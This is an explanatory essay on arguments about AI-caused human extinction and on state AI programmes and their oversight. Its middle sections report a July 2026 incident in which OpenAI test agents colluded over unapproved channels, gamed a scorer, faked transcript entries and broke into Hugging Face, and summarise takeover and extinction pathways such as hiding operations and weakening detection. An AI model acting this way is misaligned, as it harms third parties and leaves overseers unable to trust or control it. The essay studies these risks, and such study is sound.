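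Yudkowsky and Soares see the fourth premise as the main difficulty. Engineers can practise on AI that is too weak to escape, but their methods must also work on the first AI that is strong enough, and they cannot try again if the methods fail. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which nobody can repair after launch. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can control a system in many ways without understanding its aims, for example by limiting its access, monitoring it, building in automatic cut-offs and using other AI systems to defend against it. They also rely on their forecast of slow adoption, but that fits hospitals and banks better than AI companies, which use their newest models for their own code and research before anyone else can use them. METR ran a pilot study of the risk from this internal use in February and March 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta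 and OpenAI taking part. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the chance of a "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run inside a company without its permission.

As for the last premise, Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to want matter and energy for its own purposes, and to build factories and power plants until the Earth is too hot for people. They think it would do this without hating people, as a builder destroys an ants' nest without hating ants. It might also kill people sooner to stop them from building a rival AI. Others answer that an AI that cared even slightly about people could leave them the Earth and give up almost nothing, since the planet receives only about half a billionth of the sun's light. Yudkowsky replied in a 2024 essay that a man with $170 billion will not give a stranger $77 just because it is an equally small share of his fortune.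 Christiano was less sure than Yudkowsky, and in 2023 put the chance of an AI takeover that kills most people at half the chance of any AI takeover. This premise is the least certain of the five because it depends on the preferences of a machine that nobody has built. An existential catastrophe could happen even if the premise is false.

### The break-in of July 2026

Until this year, nearly all the evidence for the middle premises came from experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible. Booth judged the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and noted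 that the same behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, investigate on its premises for six days. They published their findings in August, in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and each was supposed to work alone. By mistake, some of their tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, mostly about how to cheat the program that scored the test. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face to look for clues to how the scoring worked.

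The investigators were surprised by how well the agents organised themselves. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. Some acted as recruiters, pressing agents with little left to lose to ruin their own runs in experiments that would help the rest. Of 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Frontier models write out their reasoning as they work, and when investigators say that an agent "believed" or "wanted" something, they are mostly relying on this text. At least one agent declined to join and described the attack as malicious. Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version on the forum LessWrong, singled out that passage for praise.

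About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained entries that agents had faked. Those they found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out that they had missed better fakes. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, which they thought would check the transcripts for cheating, but OpenAI had not switched on any such check. Greenblatt (2026), in his own summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The worst example he gives is a proposed software change with a misleading description.

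The incident is strong evidence for the second premise. OpenAI wanted to measure a skill, and hundreds of its agents pursued high scores by means the company had never approved. OpenAI first treated the incident as a security problem, and later concluded that the models had been "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks" (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*). The incident also gives some support to the third premise, because some agents joined the attack to obtain passwords or shared computing resources, which are useful for many purposes. However, they sought these things to pass a test, and no one has shown that any of them wanted lasting power.

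The incident is mixed evidence for the fourth premise. OpenAI did not stop the attack for several days, and agents had been using unapproved message boards during training since May. But Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, many had stopped running the day before, and they never found a general way to fool the scorer. The incident provides almost no evidence about whether such agents would knowingly kill people. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of whether the agents would have done more severe harm in other circumstances, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern. One LessWrong reader wanted investigators of such incidents to have the access and independence that American air-crash investigators have. The main model involved was also unusually persistent and had been built by OpenAI for internal research, so the public's chatbots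 may be less inclined to behave this way.

Cotra drew a much more alarming conclusion than the joint report did. In the cheating publicly known six months earlier, a single agent typically edited a test or looked up an answer. Compared with that, she wrote, the events of July felt like "more than 50% of the way" to a complete takeover by AI (Cotra, 2026, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). She expects that within about six months frontier agents will be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. They could then bring newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect it, while the company handed more and more of its work to AI. Once governments and armies depended on the same AI systems, the agents could seize power by force.

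Each of these steps is possible, but "more than 50% of the way" is an impression rather than a measurement, because nobody knows the whole distance. The later steps also differ in kind from the early ones. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, while such a takeover would require thousands of them to stay hidden for months from a company that now knows what to look for. Cotra worries that agents in a future incident would cover their tracks better, so people might not get another warning as clear as this one.

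### The UN panel's reading

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Yoshua Bengio co-chairs with one other person. The panel chose the break-in as the subject of its first short study, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, released on 21 September 2026. The study treats the break-in as one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of a possible route to loss of control. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions had now come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it.

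The panel's three conditions match the first, second and fourth premises of the extinction argument, but in a milder form. The agents needed enough skill to break into one company, far less than superintelligence, and people lost control for days and then regained it. The experts were not reassured that this incident ended, since more capable agents might understand the safeguards and plan around them. The Associated Press described the study as a warning of "a slight but real potential of catastrophic and irreversible harm" (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, so "slight" is better read as a reporter's paraphrase than as a scientific finding.

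Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel misidentified the problem. They think a company ran a dangerous test with poor oversight, and that talk of "loss of control" makes its misconduct look like a technical mystery. In their view, existing rules on corporate liability are a better remedy than new computational safeguards. The panel had already conceded part of this in its press release, which gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. Both explanations can be true, just as a chemical plant can explode both because its owner was careless and because the chemical was unstable. But they suggest different remedies. If carelessness was the whole problem, any laboratory could avoid a repeat by isolating its test machines properly. If ordinary training methods also produce agents that behave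 like this, isolation only works until the agents are good enough to defeat it, or until someone deliberately connects them to the internet to do a job.

### Why Anthropic's models were probably safe in July

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that its own models would not cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It says that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do much harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed a severe form that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. If it has missed one, it claims only that its other safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic says its case could fail if models have more covert ability or recognise tests more often than it believes, or if dangerous abilities or tendencies appear suddenly as models grow.

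METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples the company had kept out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

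This is good news about July 2026, because a system that is unlikely to cause any catastrophe is even less likely to cause extinction. But if the models were safe mainly because they were not capable enough, more capable models will be less safe unless alignment and safeguards also improve. The review therefore contradicts both the claim that that summer's models were close to killing everyone and the claim that developers already know how to control much stronger ones. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it removed nothing.

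### What it takes to kill everyone

Even a hostile AI that had escaped all control would have to kill people all over the world, including islanders, submarine crews and the staff of Antarctic bases. A disaster that killed 99.99% of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people would leave more than 800,000 alive. To bring humanity below 5,000, the threshold that the 2022 forecasting tournament used for extinction, it would have to kill more than 99.9999%. A small remnant might recover. One disputed genetic study, published in *Science* in 2023, estimated that humanity's ancestors once fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals and stayed near that number for more than 100,000 years. Still, *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, concludes that extinction cannot be ruled out, and points out that some cataclysms of the distant past might have wiped out humans if they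 had happened today.

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American institute known for its studies of nuclear strategy, asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to prove the hypothesis wrong. They studied three means: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate.

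They judged nuclear war the least able to cause extinction. They considered three ways AI might cause a nuclear war. A government could give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI could deceive leaders with false messages or false technical data, or it could gain control of the weapons without permission. But Vermeer writes that some people would very probably survive even if an AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. There are too few warheads to target everyone or to contaminate all usable farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

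The RAND researchers were more worried about pathogens. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes them as saying they could not tell whether this was a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility". The main obstacle is that communities would isolate themselves once they saw that a pandemic threatened the species, so the AI would have to reach and kill them some other way. Before that, it would need human helpers or capable robots to do the physical work. The pandemic would also kill the people who run the power stations and data centres the AI depends on.

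The climate scenario came closest to refuting RAND's hypothesis. The team thought ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because some people could live near the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does, and enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to organise production on an enormous scale and hide its purpose and effects from international monitoring until it had made enough. The team called this a true extinction threat, but found it unclear what AI would add, because people could do the same.

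From the three cases, the researchers drew up four things that an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they help it and do not discover the plan
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it are gone

They concluded that the attempt would fail without all four, though someone could plausibly create an AI that had them, perhaps unintentionally. Vermeer opposes stopping AI development because he thinks people value its benefits too much to give them up over such an uncertain danger. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful heat-trapping gases, better surveillance for pandemics, and research on AI safety.

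The July incident bears on only some of the four requirements. The agents showed skill at breaking into computers and some interest in hiding what they had done, but they controlled no physical equipment and depended completely on machines that people ran. The last requirement may be the hardest to meet, because an AI that wanted to survive would need robots able to mine, build and repair everything it runs on. An AI that planned well would have a strong reason to keep people alive until it had such robots, so extinction would come some time after the loss of control.

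That delay is central to *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group. The group argues that an AI would only need to frighten, trick or pay enough people to gain control, and could then cause extinction by any method, over any length of time. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in a country they want to rule. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in 8,000 of the country's population. The group also objects that RAND considered only three methods of extinction, when a superintelligence might think of another.

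This is a sound criticism of RAND's method, which treats extinction as a single operation against people who are still free to resist. The Dutch example is less convincing, because an army on the ground backed up the bombers and most Dutch people survived the occupation. It shows how a population can lose control without dying out. A reader of the reply also complained that it gave no concrete example of a method RAND had missed.

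Yudkowsky and Soares would also dispute the first item on RAND's list, the finding that extinction was implausible in its scenarios unless someone intended it. In their book, people die because an AI that has already taken control uses up what they need to live, even if it does not want them dead. Humans have destroyed many species without meaning to, by clearing forests or bringing rats to islands. RAND's finding is therefore best read as applying to an AI that has not yet taken control. It is fairly reassuring about a sudden attack by a system that depends on human labour, but has little bearing on a world in which machines already run the economy.

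### Losing power slowly

Such a world could come about even if no AI system ever turned on its makers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that step-by-step improvements in AI could be enough to cause an existential catastrophe. David Krueger, whose warning about humanity losing all power appears earlier, is a co-author. The paper's premise is that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does those jobs better and more cheaply, that need disappears, and ordinary people may lose much of their influence.

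This could happen without anyone intending it. A company that lets AI make its decisions gains an advantage over one that insists on human managers, and a cautious country may fall behind less cautious ones. The changes also reinforce each other. Wealth from automated companies can buy political influence, which can be used to loosen the rules on automation. AI that produces most of what people read and watch can shape what they demand from politicians. Oil-rich countries are a partial precedent, because governments funded by oil instead of taxes have often paid less attention to what their citizens want.

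People would presumably notice, and they could vote for limits or for a share in the machines' earnings while their votes still counted. A small group of owners or officials might also keep firm control of the AI. That would be a disaster for everyone else, and perhaps a permanent dictatorship, but humanity would survive. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, notes that they all assume AI keeps improving without interruption as it displaces people. Chip factories depend on long supply chains and stable governments, so a collapsing society might not be able to keep improving AI.

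The step from powerlessness to extinction is the weakest part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues mostly argue that people could permanently lose their influence, which would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone lived. For people to die out, an economy that no longer needed them would have to take the land, water and energy that keep them alive, without anyone caring enough to prevent it. As engines replaced horses and mules on American farms and roads, the number of these animals fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Horses survived because people still liked to keep them. Whether an automated economy would keep people for some similar reason depends on what its machines value, which is the subject of the argument's second premise.

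This slow route would leave more time to react, probably decades, but there might be no single event, like the July break-in, to alarm governments into acting. Kulveit and colleagues think preventing it would take regulation and international coordination as well as new research. A country that slowed down alone would give up some of the benefits of automation, and it could still lose its influence to automated economies elsewhere.

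## What AI research do governments run, and who checks it?

No government has announced that it is trying to build superintelligence in the older, strict sense. The public programmes of late 2026 mostly apply AI to science and war, and depend on companies for the strongest models. The American government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says the country is "in a race for Super Intelligence", but the flagship project it describes is a science programme.

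### The Genesis Mission

That project is the Genesis Mission. The order that created it, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), put the Department of Energy in charge. The department owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers and 17 national laboratories, three of which design and maintain nuclear weapons. The order requires it to join the supercomputers and the government's scientific data into one platform, train models on the data, and build AI agents that can test hypotheses and run experiments. It had 270 days to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem. Fourteen other federal agencies take part.

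On 22 July 2026 the department chose the first 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. According to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on a Chinese business-news site, universities lead 168 projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. The subjects include fusion, new materials, quantum computing and particle physics. The federal government has pledged more than $5 billion to the whole mission, only part of which goes to these projects, and outside partners have pledged over $800 million. Microsoft's contribution includes $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits, and IBM is offering access to quantum computers that it values at $50 million.

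The most ambitious project, Prometheus, is led by Idaho National Laboratory and is meant to produce a nuclear reactor that AI helps to design, build and run. It has $60 million over three years and aims to at least double the speed of the work and cut operating costs by more than half. Most of the other teams have nine months to prove themselves, and the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory expects only about one in ten of them to go on to the next phase. Some scientists worry that this timetable favours quick demonstrations over basic research.

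The mission's stated goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years. This is ambitious but far from superintelligence, and most of the work is applying models or training specialised ones. Some of it is still relevant to the experts' worries, because an agent that can plan and run chemistry experiments has skills that AI research also needs. The laboratories also do secret work. In 2025 Los Alamos moved a supercomputer running OpenAI's models onto a classified network, where scientists from all three weapons laboratories could use it.

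### The order, the accord and the Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed two documents about AI, the first of which was the order that renamed it. Stanciuc and Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) describe only provisions about terminology, none of which funds or restricts research. The new legal definition is the part most likely to matter later, because the president's science adviser must also propose changes to other laws to match it. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, some programmes that now legally count as AI might no longer do so.

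The second document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is an agreement with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies with frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking other systems
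- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all the others

The clause about hacking followed a summer in which Anthropic reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that the measures might one day become law. For now the accord has no penalties or deadlines. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Vice-President JD Vance praised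 the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign the accord. Both run data centres that hold secret government work. None of the published descriptions of the accord mentions research that the government does itself. The accord could affect such research indirectly, since agencies use the signatories' models, but an agency that retrained a model on its own classified data would have made no commitment under it.

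The Super Intelligence Force, announced five days later, does no research either. Its task, in Trump's words, is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" while protecting Americans' interests (ABC News, 2026, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*). It coordinates the government's dealings with companies, consumers, religious groups and operators of critical infrastructure. It has no budget or legal authority, and it answers to the president and his chief of staff. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the intelligence director; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director; and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Ferguson's commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR over agents that escaped their test environments, so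 he is investigating companies that the Force is supposed to work with. He can demand documents from them as the commission's chair, but not as a leader of the Force, which has no such power.

### American military AI

Maven is the best-known American military AI system. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to develop software that could identify people and vehicles in drone video. Google worked on it at first, but let its contract lapse after thousands of employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, now supplies the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite pictures, drone video and other intelligence on one screen, marks possible targets and helps officers match weapons to them. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to nearly $1.3 billion. In September 2026 the trade publication Defense One ran an article titled *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything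 app*. Maven applies existing AI to war. People still decide whether to fire, though they may have only seconds to consider the software's suggestions.

In July 2025 the Pentagon also signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI to adapt frontier models to military tasks. This is also applied work, although the companies are working to make the underlying models much more capable for their own reasons.

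On 30 September 2026, Pete Hegseth, the American defense secretary, announced a planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which would focus on weapons. Led by a four-star officer, it is meant to spread drones and robots through all the armed services. American combatant commands normally direct forces in the field, while the services buy the equipment. The new command would do some of both. "We will fuse procurement with operations at scale", Hegseth said (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An interim team, Project Agincourt, has a year to test the idea, and each service will set up a smaller command of its own (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

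The US Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. It is planned for 1 October 2027, but Congress must pass a law first. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that its start-up money depends on a budget bill that may not pass. The Pentagon has requested $74 billion for drone and counter-drone technology as part of an attempt to triple spending on autonomous warfare, according to Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal.

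A drone that can find a tank by itself needs nothing close to superintelligence, but such weapons still matter to the extinction argument. RAND's researchers concluded that an AI would need control of key physical systems to kill everyone, and a large fleet of networked autonomous weapons is one such system. How much the fleet adds to the risk depends on whether a single intruder, human or machine, could take over all of it.

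Hegseth also announced Project Meridian, a study of future warfare. Its three directors are Elon Musk; Palmer Luckey, who co-founded the weapons company Anduril; and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House. Musk and Luckey run companies that sell to the Pentagon, and they will advise it on what it will need.

In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on AI more advanced than any that exists, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most of what a person can. No other American military body has a mandate that comes near superintelligence. The committee will study such systems but not build them, and its report is due in January 2027.

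### China

China's central plans are mainly about using AI throughout the economy. The State Council, the country's cabinet, published the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in 2017. The plan's goals for 2030 are to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation and to have a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan, about $140 billion. A second State Council document, the "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Neither document makes superintelligence a goal.

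Some state-backed laboratories have more ambitious goals than the central plans. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with support from the national and city governments, works toward AGI. Its director, Zhu Songchun, left a professorship in Los Angeles to run it. In 2023 he urged China's main political advisory body to give AGI the same importance that Mao's government had given to nuclear weapons and satellites. But he doubts that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI, and his institute works on systems that learn from less data and act in a physical or simulated world. Other public laboratories, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, train large models and share computing power with universities. Private companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, build the country's strongest models.

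China specialists disagree about what the Chinese state is trying to achieve with AI. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have argued since 2023 that it is seriously pursuing human-level AI, by several routes at once. *Full Stack* (2025), by Kyle Chan and colleagues at RAND, describes an industrial policy that supports every layer of the AI industry, from chips to applications, with economic growth as a central aim. Both accounts can be right, because ministries, cities and laboratories in China often pursue different aims under the same plan. There is little evidence of a national push towards superintelligence in particular.

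The People's Liberation Army (PLA) calls its goal "intelligentised" warfare, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from procurement records. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at CSET examined 343 AI contracts from 2020 and estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Most of the contracts were for practical uses such as drones, predicting equipment failures, and analysing intelligence. In 2025, Cole McFaul and colleagues, also at CSET, examined 2,857 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence firms and research institutes still won the most contracts, but about three-quarters of the suppliers with at least two contracts were newer kinds of vendor that reported no state ownership.

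The PLA can also use civilian AI without buying it. In 2024, Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, described adapting Meta's Llama model into a military chatbot called ChatBIT. Meta's terms forbade military use, but anyone could download the model's weights.

### Russia, Britain and India

Vladimir Putin approved Russia's national AI strategy in 2019 and updated it in 2024. The state-controlled bank Sberbank builds one of the country's main language models, but sanctions limit Russia's supply of advanced chips. Russia's most visible research concerns weapons for the war in Ukraine, and some of it builds on foreign technology. Defense One reported in September 2026 that Russia was using American-built AI for attack drones, hacking bots and false news stories. Russia is therefore unlikely to be first to build superintelligence, but it could still put weak AI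 into dangerous places.

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, is unusual because it focuses on the dangers of AI. It has a budget of about £66 million a year. It tests frontier models, often before release, for skills such as hacking and helping to make biological weapons, and studies how people might lose control of AI. India's AI mission, approved in 2024 with about $1.25 billion over five years, is more typical of middle-sized powers. It pays for shared chips and models that work in Indian languages.

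### How public money compares with company money

The companies spend far more on general AI than any of these civilian programmes. In early 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of roughly $650 billion for the year, most of it on data centres and chips for AI. The federal pledge to the Genesis Mission, which covers more than one year, is less than 1% of that. Basu notes that OpenAI alone was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in September, six times the pledge. The Manhattan Project, to which officials compare the mission, cost about $2 billion at the time, or around $30 billion in today's money.

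The Pentagon's $74 billion looks more like a company's budget, but most of it would buy aircraft, boats, sensors and interceptors rather than AI research. Company figures also overstate research, because a data centre mostly serves paying customers and spends only part of its time on training and experiments.

The state's share of AI investment is much larger in China. Analysts at Bank of America estimated in mid-2025 that the country would invest 600 to 700 billion yuan in AI that year, including up to 400 billion yuan (about $56 billion) from the government. The forecast covered chips, data centres and power as well as research.

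A government can steer AI companies without outspending them. It can buy their products, give them access to land and electricity, restrict their exports, or, in an emergency, order them to put its work first. Spending does indicate who could train a frontier model soon. In the United States, several companies could, but the government would need help from one of them or years of preparation.

### The American checks

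The United States has more published checks on state AI research than China or Russia, but few of them address the development of a dangerous general model. The table lists the main checks.

| Check | What it covers | Force | Classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves | binding, but officials can waive its reviews | yes |
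| Order of June 2026 | hacking skills of companies' models | voluntary for companies | the test itself is secret |
| Accord of September 2026 | companies' frontier models | voluntary | not mentioned |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | companies' models | voluntary | mostly not |
| White House budget office rules of 2025 | civilian agencies' use of AI | binding | national security systems exempt |
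| Congress | all programmes, through laws and budgets | binding | yes, sometimes for a few members only |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | audits for Congress | recommendations only | yes, with limits at spy agencies |
| Inspectors general | waste and abuse inside each agency | recommendations only | yes |

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon rewrote in January 2023, is the main rule on autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, and lawyers must check that the weapons comply with the laws of war. Some defensive systems, such as guns that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship, are exempt from the senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive it when the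 military need is urgent. The directive also leaves a large gap, because it mostly doesn't cover Maven, which suggests targets for people to attack, or the training of a general model, however capable, until someone builds it into a weapon.

The June order covers general models, but only their ability to hack. Under its text in the Federal Register, the developer of a model that the NSA counts as frontier may let the government examine it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft would have asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order also states that this part of it doesn't authorise compulsory licences or permits for new models. It doesn't require the NSA's secret benchmark to test for misalignment, or set up any examination of models that the government trains for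 itself. The NSA is also an awkward judge of hacking ability, because it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, and so has a use for the skills it is measuring.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where Christiano once worked, is the nearest American equivalent of the British institute. It belongs to the Commerce Department's standards agency and tests AI models by agreement with the companies that make them. The June order gives the standards agency only a consulting role. Neither the American centre nor the British institute can stop a company from releasing a model, and neither has a public mandate to inspect its own country's secret military projects.

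Congress has the strongest powers. It can refuse the funding and legislation that the Autonomous Warfare Command needs. It has required the Pentagon to report changes to Directive 3000.09 and, each year, the autonomous weapons it approves. In December 2024 it wrote into law, as a statement of policy, that AI should not weaken human control over nuclear weapons. But members of Congress learn about secret programmes from the people who run them. For the most sensitive programmes, the law lets the defence secretary inform only the chair and the senior opposition member of each defence committee, who can't discuss what they hear with their own experts.

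Several internal checks have weakened. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the inspectors general of more than a dozen agencies, including the Pentagon's. That May, Hegseth cut the staff of the office that tests weapons before full production by about half, to 46 people. These offices can still obtain classified records, but they will probably find less with fewer staff and less job security.

This work gets little ethics review. The Pentagon adopted five principles for AI in 2020, including one that people must be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. The principles guide programme managers, but nobody outside the department enforces them. University and laboratory ethics boards protect the human subjects of experiments, so they may never review a project that trains a model on physics data. Scientists who want federal money to make a virus more dangerous face special rules, but no comparable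 rules cover work to make an AI model more capable.

For a time, companies' terms of use acted as an informal check. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose, and his department declared the company a supply chain risk in response. Anthropic sued. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of the break. A supplier's refusal may delay a project but won't stop it if a competitor is willing to do the work.

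### Checks in other countries

China regulates its AI companies more strictly than the United States does. Before releasing a chatbot to the public, developers must test it, mainly for forbidden content, and register it with the internet regulator. The 2023 rules exempt research that doesn't offer a service to the public, so they don't apply to most of what a state laboratory does. A separate regulation, in force since December 2023, requires ethics review of risky research. Some kinds of research also need a second review by outside experts, including work on highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health. These reviews take place inside a system run by the Communist Party. China has published no counterpart to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and its legislature doesn't question the army in public.

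Britain's defence ministry issued rules in November 2024 that require a named senior person to answer for the risks of each AI project. Parliamentary committees and the National Audit Office can examine the ministry's programmes, but their access to secret ones is restricted. Russia publishes little about military AI, and no independent body there can challenge the defence ministry over it.

### What outsiders cannot know

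Nobody outside government can add up what states spend on AI research. The Pentagon's first count of its AI projects reached 685 by early 2021, but the GAO reported that it left out classified ones. American spy agencies publish a single total for their national programme, $76.5 billion in 2024, without saying how much of it goes to AI. Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of CSET estimated that the Chinese government spent between $2 billion and $8.4 billion on AI research in 2018, and their range for military research was proportionally the widest. Procurement notices have since given researchers more data, but the PLA doesn't advertise its most secret contracts and can stop publishing the others.

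Outsiders also don't know whether any agency has secretly trained a frontier-scale model, or how AI agents behave on classified networks. The public learned of the July break-in because the agents attacked another company, which went to the police, and because OpenAI later let outside investigators read the transcripts. If agents on a classified network attacked another system there, the victim and the investigators would work for the government, and the transcripts would be classified.

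## Does a race between states make disaster more likely?

A government that can't see how far a rival has got with AI may assume the worst and skip precautions to stay ahead. If the rival reasons the same way, both will build AI less carefully than either would alone. Researchers have modelled this mathematically to help show when a race is dangerous.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number for how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore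 has a 30% chance of causing one.

Every team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is how much the team minds that outcome. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

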